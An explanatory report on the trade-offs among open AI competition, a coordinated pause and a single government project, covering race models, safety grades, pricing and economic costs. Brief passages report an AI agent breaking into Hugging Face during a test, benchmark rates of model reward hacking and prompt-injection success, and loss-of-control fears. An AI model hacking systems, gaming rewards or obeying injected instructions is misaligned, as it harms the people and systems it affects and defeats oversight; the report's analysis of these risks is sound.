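# Open competition, a coordinated pause or a single government project: the trade-offs between three ways of developing advanced AI

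## What are the three regimes, and which is the world in?

A few organisations, called frontier developers, train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Most are private companies that compete with one another. As their models take on longer and harder work, governments, companies and researchers disagree about whether that competition should continue. The main proposals fall into three groups. Under open competition, several companies and countries develop frontier AI as fast as they choose, with no binding limit on capabilities. Under a coordinated pause, the leading developers or states agree to stop or slow specified AI development for a time or until certain conditions are met. Under a single government project, a national programme directed by the government takes over or replaces the country's competing frontier developers.

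### The technology and its dangers

A trained AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, the model weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without having to train it, so a theft can wipe out a developer's lead, the time by which it is ahead of the next developer. Training takes compute, the computing power of specialised chips. Engineers count compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Frontier models need so much compute that only rich companies and states can pay for it.

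AI development may lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people, and to superintelligence, which would far exceed the best humans in almost every intellectual field. President Trump signed an order in 2026 that requires the executive branch to write "super intelligence" where it used to write "AI", according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026). A US official who uses the term may therefore mean an ordinary chatbot. The technical meaning is the one relevant to the choice of regime.

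Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. A model's behaviour comes from training rather than line-by-line programming, so engineers have to infer from tests what it will do. In the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), Nat Purser, whose institute supports compulsory audits of frontier developers, says oversight is getting harder while the models get more powerful.

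The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that argues for a worldwide halt, names four kinds of catastrophe that AI could lead to in the *Summary* of its paper *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. People could lose control of AI systems that pursue goals of their own. Malicious or reckless people could misuse AI, for instance to make biological weapons. Two great powers could go to war over it. A small group could use it to seize power and impose lasting authoritarian rule on a society.

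People disagree about how likely any of this is. MIRI expects present methods to lead by default to loss of control, probably ending in human extinction. In 2025 Dario Amodei, who heads the frontier developer Anthropic, put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, according to the Associated Press. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see inside it, and whether they are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong, rather than being fixed like the odds of a dice roll. The two positions support different regimes. If nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence, stopping its development reduces the risk much more than managing it carefully. If care makes the difference, the important questions are who is in charge and how much time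 they have.

### Who trains, who stops and who has access

Three questions separate the regimes: who may train frontier models, who decides when to stop, and who gets to use the results.

| | Open competition | Coordinated pause | Single government-led project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may train | Any company or state with the chips, staff and money | Nobody beyond the agreed limit; other AI work continues | One national programme and its contractors |
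| Who decides when to stop | Each developer for itself | The parties to the agreement, or a body they set up | The government |
| Who gets access | Customers, and anyone at all where a developer publishes its weights | Users keep existing models and wait for the next | Whomever the government admits |

These are pure types, and each covers a wide range.

If companies compete without any rules, a few company heads decide whether to release a model. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, compares their position with the American president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons. In both cases one individual can make a decision that could harm millions, though the harm from an AI model comes later, through the people who use it. Audits and compulsory incident reports would constrain the companies somewhat, and a government power to intervene would go further. The AI Kill Switch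 Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives, includes such a power (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). It would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Companies would have to keep the ability to shut these systems down, and the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or a shutdown after a serious incident.

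Two days before sponsors introduced the bill, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. The bill as introduced might not have covered that breach, because its definitions are limited to incidents outside structured testing, in systems that a company offers to others. The breach began inside an internal test of a model that OpenAI had not released.

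Under strict licensing, a developer needs a permit before it trains or releases a model. This is the tightest form of regulation that still counts as competition, because several companies can hold permits and keep competing. If the state refuses all permits for models above some level of capability, licensing becomes a pause.

Pauses differ in length and even more in whom they bind. At the small end, Anthropic has set itself a rule to wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help improve future ones, a delay that could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). No rival has to do the same, so this is at most an early form of a coordinated pause. A national law would bind every developer in one country, but developers abroad could carry on. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed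 one that would ban superintelligence, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal department for AI, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026).

MIRI wants a global pause, in two stages. The first is an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional means for states to detect and shut down dangerous AI projects. States could build this without first committing to use it. The second is a long moratorium on frontier development that would still allow narrow AI in fields such as medicine. Such an agreement has to state which activities it forbids, how the parties will check on each other, and what happens to violators. Without those provisions, a pause mainly holds back developers who were already inclined to be careful.

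Government involvement can start with an ordinary defence contract, under which the state buys AI from companies that continue to compete. Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI*, which takes America's public power corporation, the Tennessee Valley Authority, as its precedent, collects intermediate forms from current debate. They include public management of computing capacity and "golden shares", a special kind of stock that would let a government veto a company's decisions when public safety is at stake. Like defence contracts, these fall short of a single project. Gibbons notes that a commission that advises Congress on China went further in 2024 and recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program", a reference to the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb, to race to advanced AI. The furthest step is outright nationalisation, which Ackerman demands in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*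 (2026) on the ground that oligarchs cannot be left in charge of a weapon of mass destruction. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents such demands as a pattern that returns with every major technological revolution.

A government project also need not be a race. MIRI harshly criticises what it calls a "US National Project", by which it means a programme to reach superintelligence before any other country. A government programme with a different purpose, such as one ordered to stop at a stated level of capability, should be judged separately. The other regimes also vary. For example, competition among audited companies is a different proposal from competition among unaudited ones, and an argument against one may not apply to the other.

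MIRI adds a further possibility, in which states restrain each other by threatening to sabotage rival AI projects. Such threats are a response to another country's AI development and could arise alongside any of the three regimes.

### Four criteria

Economic benefit is the value people gain from AI in goods, services, income and scientific discovery, including how soon they gain it and how widely it spreads. Timing matters because a five-year delay in a treatment, for example, harms everyone who falls ill during those years.

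Time for safety work is the period in which developers and outsiders can test a model, improve its alignment and secure its weights before it or a successor can do serious damage. The length of this period depends heavily on the developer's lead. A developer two months ahead of its nearest rival can spend roughly two months on extra testing before it falls behind, but it may instead use that time to make the model more capable.

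A compliance incentive is what an actor gains or loses by keeping to a rule or agreement when it could break it. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, for example, a company that defied an emergency order would be fined up to $20 million a day. At the maximum rate, the fines would equal a year's revenue after 25 days for a system that only just meets the bill's revenue test of $500 million a year, but after 1,000 days for one that earns $20 billion a year. The same rule can thus be a strong incentive for a small developer and a weak one for the company whose compliance matters most. The incentive also depends on the chance of detection and the prospect that a rival will cheat first.

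Pluralism means that many independent actors have access to AI and influence over how it is used. Many actors can have access without having much influence. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers a single project that lets many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them. Access would then be broad, but one organisation would still decide which models exist. That organisation could also end the arrangement, because its survival would not depend on keeping customers.

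A regime that does well on one criterion often does badly on another. Suppose that five companies each want six months to test a new model, but each fears that a rival will release first. If a government merges them into one project, it can take the six months because no domestic competitor can overtake it. But before the merger, if one company built a dangerous or secretly biased system, the other four had engineers who could recognise it and a commercial reason to expose it. Those engineers now work for the project, so the merger that allowed time for safety testing also removed some of the outsiders best placed to notice abuse.

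Forethought identifies both effects but doubts that the gain in time is as large as it looks. Teams inside one project may still race each other, foreign rivals would remain, and regulation could slow five separate companies without merging them. The loss of outside scrutiny is also uncertain, since the project's designers could include transparency requirements and limits on its authority. Forethought's best guess, in a rough research note, is that centralisation would probably do more harm than good.

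### Where things stood in late 2026

In early December 2026 the world was much closer to open competition than to either alternative. MIRI judged in April that governments were mostly leaving development and the key decisions to the companies. Restraint has grown since then but is still largely voluntary. Six technology companies have signed an accord with the White House on safety controls and audits, and on 3 December they agreed dates for its first steps (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). Congress has several bills before it but, according to the Associated Press, no consensus on which ideas could become law. That may change in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at no less than 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate.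 Trump still resists anything that might hold the industry back. The United States and China agreed in November that humans should take part in military decisions that use AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said this would not affect their competition for AI supremacy (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The agreement he described restricts one use of AI and leaves both countries free to train more capable models.

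Even so, government involvement is increasing. Washington is tightening China's access to advanced chips, and in October Trump put his director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). No government is publicly known to run a frontier AGI project. The evidence for this is strongest in the United States, where the programme most often compared to the Manhattan Project, the Genesis Mission, is a Department of Energy scientific platform that relies on private developers. Industry has pledged it $2.5 billion in compute, access to models and other support, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Secret programmes are harder to rule out in any country.

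## Does competition make developers less careful?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) is the starting point for most formal work on whether the fear of being overtaken makes developers careless. It models unregulated competition, in which only a team's own fear of disaster keeps it from cutting precautions.

### A race between two teams

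Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions don't affect this risk.

Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds losing. At e = 0 it does not care who wins, while at e = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. Every team chooses the safety level that serves it best given what the others choose, a situation that game theorists call a Nash equilibrium.

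Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by going below s − D. By going just below it, the follower gets a safe AI with a probability of almost s − D, so overtaking is worth almost s − D. If the follower lets the leader win, the leader succeeds with probability s and the follower values that success at 1 − e, so holding back is worth s(1 − e). The follower therefore has nothing to gain from overtaking as long as

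s − D ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ D/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning, so it chooses s = D/e, or complete safety if D/e is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

With a lead of D = 0.2 and full enmity (e = 1), the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, which leaves an 80% risk of disaster. At e = 0.5 it chooses 0.4, and the risk is 60%. The follower could then win with a safety level just under 0.2, but that would be worth no more to it than letting the leader win (0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2). If the leader chose 0.5 instead, overtaking would be worth almost 0.3 to the follower, and letting the leader win would be worth only 0.25. The follower would overtake with a safety level below 0.3, so the leader's extra caution would raise the risk of disaster from 60% to more than 70%.

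These percentages depend on the model's own units, so they are not forecasts. A lead of 0.2 means the leader is ahead by a fifth of what a team could gain by dropping every precaution. A two-month lead therefore counts for more when precautions take less time. It is a lead of 0.2 if full precautions add ten months to development, and 0.5 if better methods cut that to four months.

The model has no regulator. If an enforced rule forbade any team from going below a safety level of 0.6, with D = 0.2 and e = 1 as before, the follower could not overtake a leader at 0.8 without breaking the rule. The leader would choose 0.8 instead of 0.2, well above the legal minimum, because the rule also binds the rival that was forcing it to hurry. The result for unregulated competition therefore does not carry over to competition under enforced standards.

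### How many teams, and what they know

To study larger races, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is large, skill decides the race and skimping on safety adds little. With µ = 2 and full enmity, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
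| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams raise the risk mainly because they shrink the best team's lead. With µ = 2, the best team is ahead of the next by 0.67 on average when there are two teams and by 0.33 when there are five. Less enmity lowers the risk in every case. For two teams that know each other's capability, halving enmity cuts the risk from 42% to 23%.

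Armstrong and colleagues concluded, to their surprise, that teams would be safest if they knew nothing about anyone's capability. A team without this information cannot tell whether it is in a close race, and a small cut in safety adds little to its chance of winning. Once capabilities are public, the leader in a close race knows that it must cut its precautions to stay ahead.

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, but they can make it safer when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than to beat one. Armstrong and colleagues still thought that encouraging teams to merge was usually the most helpful way to influence the number of teams. Their model covers only the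 risk of disaster, so it leaves out the loss of pluralism when teams merge.

### What later models change

In the older model, the slightest advantage wins the race for certain. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, made the outcome depend partly on luck, so that a small lead in performance only improves the odds. This usually lowers the danger, because cutting corners improves a competitor's chances by less. When capabilities are public, competitors who learn that they are far apart compete less, while those who learn that they are close cut their precautions drastically. Unless small leads are very decisive, the first effect is larger, and public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge. The older model's case for secrecy therefore depends on its extreme assumption that any lead guarantees victory.

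Another assumption is that only the winner can cause a disaster. In the 2022 draft of Emery-Xu and colleagues' paper, the loser's system can also do harm. This raises the risk because losers tend to be weaker teams that take fewer precautions, and because each team relies on the others' precautions instead of taking its own.

The follower is also the main source of danger in Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed*. The paper models two states that can deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. A follower that is far behind gives up, but one that is closer and very hostile to the leader risks deploying an unsafe version. The danger falls if that follower catches up. Stafford and colleagues compare this with runners near the end of a race, where those a little way behind have the most to gain from a shortcut. The title of a 2026 experiment with human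 players, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, reports the same tendency. A large lead can therefore make the leader more careful while making its closest pursuer less careful.

Stafford and colleagues also found that safety research can increase the total risk. When a technology becomes somewhat safer, competitors may deploy a more powerful version that they would otherwise have avoided. This happens more easily when enmity is low, because bitter rivals would already be taking the risk. Past a certain level of safety, further improvements always reduce the total risk.

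In Armstrong's model each team chooses once and cannot respond to the others. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that keep developing until they stop for good, with a risk of disaster that does not fall as the technology advances. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point, because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will follow. If each firm finds out only after a very long delay, it can make sense for both to race for ever, which ends in certain disaster. Shortening the delay does not always help, because at middling levels of trust it can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

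In the same model, competition is at most partly to blame, because even a monopolist would develop the technology up to some point before stopping. Competing firms never stop earlier than that. If rivals merged, they would no longer fear losing to each other, but the merged firm would still want profit.

The same economists' *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models firms that can slow down and later resume while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. When the danger is low, both firms race. When it is high, a firm that gets ahead stops at a chosen distance beyond what is known to be safe and waits for safety knowledge or its rival to catch up. When the danger is moderate, either pattern can sustain itself. Restraint becomes harder if firms can hide what their unreleased models can do, since a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. In both papers, the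 firms know how great the danger is, and a disaster wipes out their own profits. A developer that underrates the danger, or expects others to bear the harm, has less reason to stop.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model an industry whose fixed stock of resources is divided among firms, each of which splits its share between speed and safety. The more firms there are, the more of the total goes to speed, and the greater the risk of catastrophe if AGI arrives. Above a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value. Mergers, devices that commit firms to caution, and the entry of a careful public developer can each improve the outcome in some circumstances. The public developer in this model competes alongside private firms, so the result does not support a single government-led project.

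### Every project as another chance of disaster

These models are mostly about competitive pressure. Even without that pressure, if each project has some chance of building a dangerous system, having more projects makes it more likely that at least one will. For example, if each project had an independent 5% chance, the overall risk would be 5% with one project and 23% with five.

Differences in judgement make this worse. When several teams can each take a step that would affect everyone, the team that most underestimates the danger is the most likely to take it, even if they all mean well. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies this idea, known as the unilateralist's curse, to AI. It cites a 2020 survey that counted 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, including several projects run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of the 72 could have paid for frontier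 training, so far fewer are relevant to the risk of catastrophe.

The calculation also depends heavily on the projects' risks being independent. Frontier developers use similar methods, so if those methods share a flaw, five projects may succeed or fail together, and the total risk stays close to that of one project. The 5% figure can also change, because a rival that finds a fault in a competitor's model may lower the chance that anyone builds a dangerous one. An extra project adds less risk if the main danger is a flaw common to all projects than if it is one team's recklessness, and the calculation can't be used to determine which danger is greater.

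### How competition can raise safety

Rivals have other reasons to be careful. Forethought adds that developers may publish safety research to look more responsible than their competitors. They may also build safer systems if customers want them and can tell the difference. For instance, a bank whose AI agent handles payments will pay more for a model that strangers cannot trick into sending them money.

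*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) examines a case in which one provider supplies AI to several competing firms. The firms generally invest more in safety when they compete on it than when they coordinate to maximise the industry's profit. But tougher competition for customers lowers their profits, which leaves them less to invest.

Until recently, most public data on model safety came from the developers, so customers had little independent information. In December 2026 the safety company Gray Swan launched a tracker that tests rival models on 17 benchmarks, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8% of cases, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash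 in 62.8%. Another measures prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against an open model from Nvidia.

Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, hopes that the tracker will start a "race to the top". The low scores show that companies under heavy competitive pressure can build models that resist these failures, but other models scored high, so competition has not forced every company to do so. It will take more than one set of results to tell whether the gap will close now that buyers can see it.

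Both benchmarks measure faults that hurt the customer, and the argument from customer demand is strongest for such faults. Many of the worst harms would fall on people who never bought the product, such as the victims of a biological weapon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that companies may invest too little in preventing such harms, especially when they are delayed or hard to trace. Gray Swan also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure. A buyer who wants a reliable assistant has little commercial reason to pay for stronger safeguards.

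### Testing time and safety grades

The most direct evidence that competition shortens safety work concerns OpenAI. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers had six months to test GPT-4 but only days to test the newer o3, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. The newspaper's sources said OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. The report relied on eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a current tester who called the change "reckless".

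This fits the race model well, but it compares only two models at one company. Better tools could explain part of the difference, since a test that once took weeks may now take hours, but they would not explain why people involved also described less thorough tests and fewer resources. The report is good evidence that one leading developer gave up safety work for speed in 2025, but weak evidence about how common this was or whether it continued into 2026.

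The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, has outside experts grade the main developers on safety. In December 2025, few of the eight companies' grades were above a C, and all eight got Ds or Fs on "existential safety", the control of AI that could threaten humanity (Fortune, 2025). The next edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), covered nine companies and used evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. No company got above a C− on existential safety.

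The grades reflect the judgement of seven reviewers, who chose their own weights. One of them, Robert Trager, co-wrote two of the race models above. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the scores do not certify how safely a model performs in use, because they also cover matters such as governance and transparency. A company can therefore raise its grade by publishing more, even if its models become no safer.

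Three of the leading developers have the best grades, as one would expect if a lead makes it easier to be cautious, but a simpler explanation is that rich companies can hire more safety staff. Between the two editions, Meta climbed from sixth place to fourth while xAI fell from fourth to seventh, so companies in the same market moved in opposite directions. Some of the improvement may be due more to law than to competition. Five American developers published fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union, and the reviewers attributed the ratings of two Chinese companies, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, largely to Chinese regulation. However, Mistral came last even though it is based in the EU.

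The index also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to agreed danger limits, and that some of them now make such a pause depend on what their competitors do. This is a clearer sign of competitive pressure than any grade. The first three companies have the best grades, so even the developers that the panel rates as most careful are reluctant to commit to pausing alone.

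## What does each regime yield economically?

Rivalry tempts developers to cut safety work, but it also pushes them to release better models quickly and keep prices down. High profits attract new companies, and a seller that charges far more than its costs loses customers to one that charges less, so most of the gain from an innovation usually goes to buyers. William Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, estimated that American innovators kept only about 2.2% of the value their innovations created between 1948 and 2001. That is an average for an economy in which rivals could usually copy a good idea eventually, so we can infer little from it about a monopoly that can keep imitators out.

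### How fast AI gets cheaper

Developers usually charge by the token, a fragment of text a little shorter than a word. According to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), the median price fell from about $30 per million tokens in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026. But newer models do more with each token and often use more tokens per task, so economists try to track the price of a fixed level of capability instead. The main estimates differ enormously. They come from *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) and Epoch AI, a research institute that follows trends in AI.

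| Estimate | What it tracks | Cost, a year later, of what now costs $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, data to early 2025 | Cheapest model that reaches a set score | $0.11 to $11, depending on the task |
| Gundlach and colleagues, April 2024 to November 2025 | Cost of running a whole test at a given score | $10 to $20 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Cost of completing a task | About $8 |
| Zhu, January 2025 to July 2026 | List prices per token across the market, adjusted for capability | About $60 |

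The first three estimates describe a buyer with a fixed need who keeps switching to the cheapest model that meets it. Zhu's index covers the whole market, including buyers who want something better every year. It uses list prices, so it would miss any growth in private discounts. The annual fall is between 29% and 59%, depending on how Zhu treats errors in measuring capability. The index did not fall between January and July 2026. Zhu also could not establish that the price of a completed task had fallen, though the data for that test covered few models.

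Sellers rarely cut the price of an existing model, and Zhu estimates that such cuts account for a fall of only about 7% a year. Nearly all the rest of the fall comes from new models that are more capable than older ones but similarly priced. February and September 2025 account for half of the total change. The models released in those months included one from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as advocates of competition would expect, but also several from OpenAI. A monopolist that kept releasing new models would therefore produce some of the same fall.

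Gundlach and colleagues tried to measure competition's share of the fall in AI prices. Anyone can run an open-weight model, so its sellers have to charge close to cost. Prices of closed models fell somewhat faster than prices of open ones, which suggests that competition was reducing the closed developers' profit margins. Better algorithms had a larger effect, cutting costs roughly threefold each year. A single government project could still improve its algorithms, but it would have no domestic rival pushing it to do so quickly.

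The most capable models are getting more expensive to run, by a factor of 3 to 18 a year in Gundlach and colleagues' data, because they are larger and reason for longer. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that this burden will last. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of reaching any given capability soon drops. They can both be right, because the newest model is expensive when it appears and most users benefit later, when a cheaper model matches its capabilities.

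### Revenue, losses and investment

OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and Anthropic about $17 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Both figures were almost 50% higher than in the previous quarter. OpenAI's figure came from an unnamed source, the two companies have calculated revenue differently in the past, and neither figure comes from audited annual accounts.

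Annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, is less reliable still. *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026) reports that OpenAI's figure fell from about $70 billion to $50 billion in a revision that partly reflected different accounting. The figure was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged in two months, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

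PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports third-quarter operating losses of $10.9 billion for OpenAI and $567 million for Anthropic. OpenAI spent about $2.10 for every dollar it earned. Only 8.5% of ChatGPT's weekly users pay for it. Investors are paying for part of the service OpenAI's users receive, so today's prices make competition look somewhat better for users than it can be in the long run. If investors stop funding these losses, prices may rise, or some companies may fail and leave the others with fewer rivals.

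Spending on compute is also rising steeply. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, it is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, an annual rate of almost $40 billion, compared with $433 million in 2023. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet (Google's parent company), which build data centres for themselves or for customers, each made more than $40 billion of capital investments in 2025.

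### What a single project would save and lose

The main economic argument for a single project is that competitors duplicate each other's work. If five companies each spend $10 billion to train similar models, one project could train a single model and save $40 billion, or pool the chips for a training run five times as large.

The real saving would be smaller. A large share of compute is used to answer customers' requests, and that work would remain whoever owned the model. The five training runs would also differ, because companies try different methods and copy the ones that work. A project that backed one method would have no alternatives to copy if it failed. Forethought expects a central project to be more bureaucratic and possibly less innovative, and is unsure whether pooled compute would make up for this.

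A monopolist also has less reason to sell widely or cheaply. Suppose it costs $20 a month to serve one customer, and 100 million people value the service at amounts spread evenly between $0 and $100. If competition pushes the price down to $20, 80 million people buy. On average they value the service at $60, so each gains $40 a month, or $3.2 billion in total. A monopolist makes the most profit at a price of $60. Only 40 million people then buy, and they gain $0.8 billion in total while the monopolist earns $1.6 billion. The remaining $0.8 billion is lost because 40 million people who would have paid more than the service costs go without it.

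The example exaggerates the difference, since real competitors also have to recover the cost of training and can't sell at $20 indefinitely. A government also doesn't have to maximise profit. The United States provides satellite navigation signals to the world for free, and it could sell AI at cost. But if the project charged a high price or sold to only a few buyers, no rival would take its customers. If it licensed its models to competing resellers, the resellers would compete on their margins, but the project would still set the price they paid for the models.

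The project might also withhold models for reasons unrelated to money. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) notes that a government could restrict sales of AI to other countries and keep the most capable systems from its own citizens because of their military uses. He accepts that competition normally brings faster progress and more benefit to consumers than a monopoly does, but adds that this may not hold for AGI if its dangers call for closely coordinated development.

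Public money would have to replace private investment, and the sums are large by the standards of government science. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion over several years, or somewhat more than $30 billion in today's money. Anthropic now spends more than that on compute in one year. The $2.5 billion that industry has pledged to the Genesis Mission would cover Anthropic's compute spending for a little over three weeks. A government would need a budget well above NASA's, which is about $25 billion a year, to match Anthropic's compute spending, and several times as much to match the combined capital spending of the large technology companies.

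A government project that absorbed the companies would also acquire their customers, so taxpayers might not bear the whole cost. Anthropic's revenue nearly covers its operating costs, and OpenAI's covers almost half. But each restriction on sales would shift more of the cost to taxpayers. A project that kept its best models for the state would lose much of its income while paying the full cost of development.

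### What a pause stops and what it leaves running

The cost of a pause depends mainly on what it covers.

| What stops | What can continue | Main economic loss |
|---|---|---|
| Training above a set limit | Existing models and cheaper new models below the limit | Benefits of more capable models |
| Training of any new general-purpose model | Existing models | The above, plus most of the fall in prices |
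| Construction of data centres | Training and use within existing capacity | Room for more users and larger models |
| Use of existing general-purpose models | Narrow AI, such as medical software | Services that people already rely on |

If Zhu is right that prices fall mainly through new models, a ban on all new models would leave users paying close to today's prices for today's capabilities. A limit on frontier models alone would let developers keep producing cheaper versions of existing models. They could also move chips from training to serving customers. Epoch AI reports that demand for AI chips exceeds supply, so this narrower pause might make existing models easier to get.

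In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues favour something close to this if a slowdown proves necessary. Governments would first define when AI that automates AI research becomes dangerous. Past that point, they would encourage companies to move resources from the riskiest research into safety or into spreading existing AI faster. Fist and colleagues oppose broad bans on data centres and are not certain that even this narrower approach would do more good than harm.

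The economic cost of a narrow pause depends on how much people can still gain from existing models. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that frontier models cost roughly 3% as much as a person on tasks they complete about half the time. Suppose a person would charge $100 for a task and the AI costs $3. If checking the result costs $20, and having a person redo the half that fail adds an average of $50 per task, the total is $73. If checking costs $50, the total is $103 and there is no saving. The price of the AI is therefore rarely the obstacle to saving money. A company can gain a good deal from an existing model by choosing work that is easy to check, or by reorganising so that checking takes less time. More reliable models would also help, but a pause would delay them.

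Reorganisation of this kind can take decades. Electric power was available to American factories from the 1880s, but their large gain in productivity came in the 1920s, after owners rebuilt plants around separate electric motors. Software spreads faster than motors, but most companies would probably still have plenty left to do with existing models during a pause of a year or two. Current sales figures cannot settle this. According to Blake, business customers provided more than half of OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter, but that does not show whether AI raised those customers' profits.

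Opponents of a pause answer that the industry's revenue and investment depend on new models. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* links the company's rebound to demand for its newer models and its business products. OpenAI is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, 25 times its annualised revenue. Investors would hardly pay that for a loss-making company whose products had stopped improving. A long pause on training could therefore reduce investment in the data centres that run existing models, which would have some of the same effects as a pause on building them.

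This argument is strong on the companies' value but weaker on the public's loss. Some customers who buy a new model are switching from a rival's older one. If an agreement binds every developer, no company can win customers this way, and each saves the cost of training its next model. The companies' lost sales would therefore overstate society's loss. The argument is stronger against a pause that binds only some developers, because their customers could switch to the others.

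### Explosive growth

Delay would sacrifice the most economic output if AGI made the whole economy grow at an unprecedented rate. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) examines whether growth could speed up about tenfold, from 3% a year to roughly 30%. Today an economy can build more machines but cannot quickly produce more workers, so each extra machine adds less output than the one before. If AI could replace human labour in general, companies could build workers as well as machines. Doubling both would double output, and some of that output would pay for still more AI workers. Many of those workers could do research, and better technology would raise output further.

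Suppose the world produces $100 trillion a year and a pause postpones AGI by one year. If AGI raises growth from 3% to 30%, the world loses $27 trillion of output in the first year. The annual loss rises to $77 trillion by the fifth year, because the delayed economy stays a year behind one growing at 30%. If AGI raises growth only from 3% to 4%, the loss is $1 trillion in the first year and about $1.2 trillion in the fifth. These sums leave out the lives that earlier treatments might save and the question of who would own the extra output.

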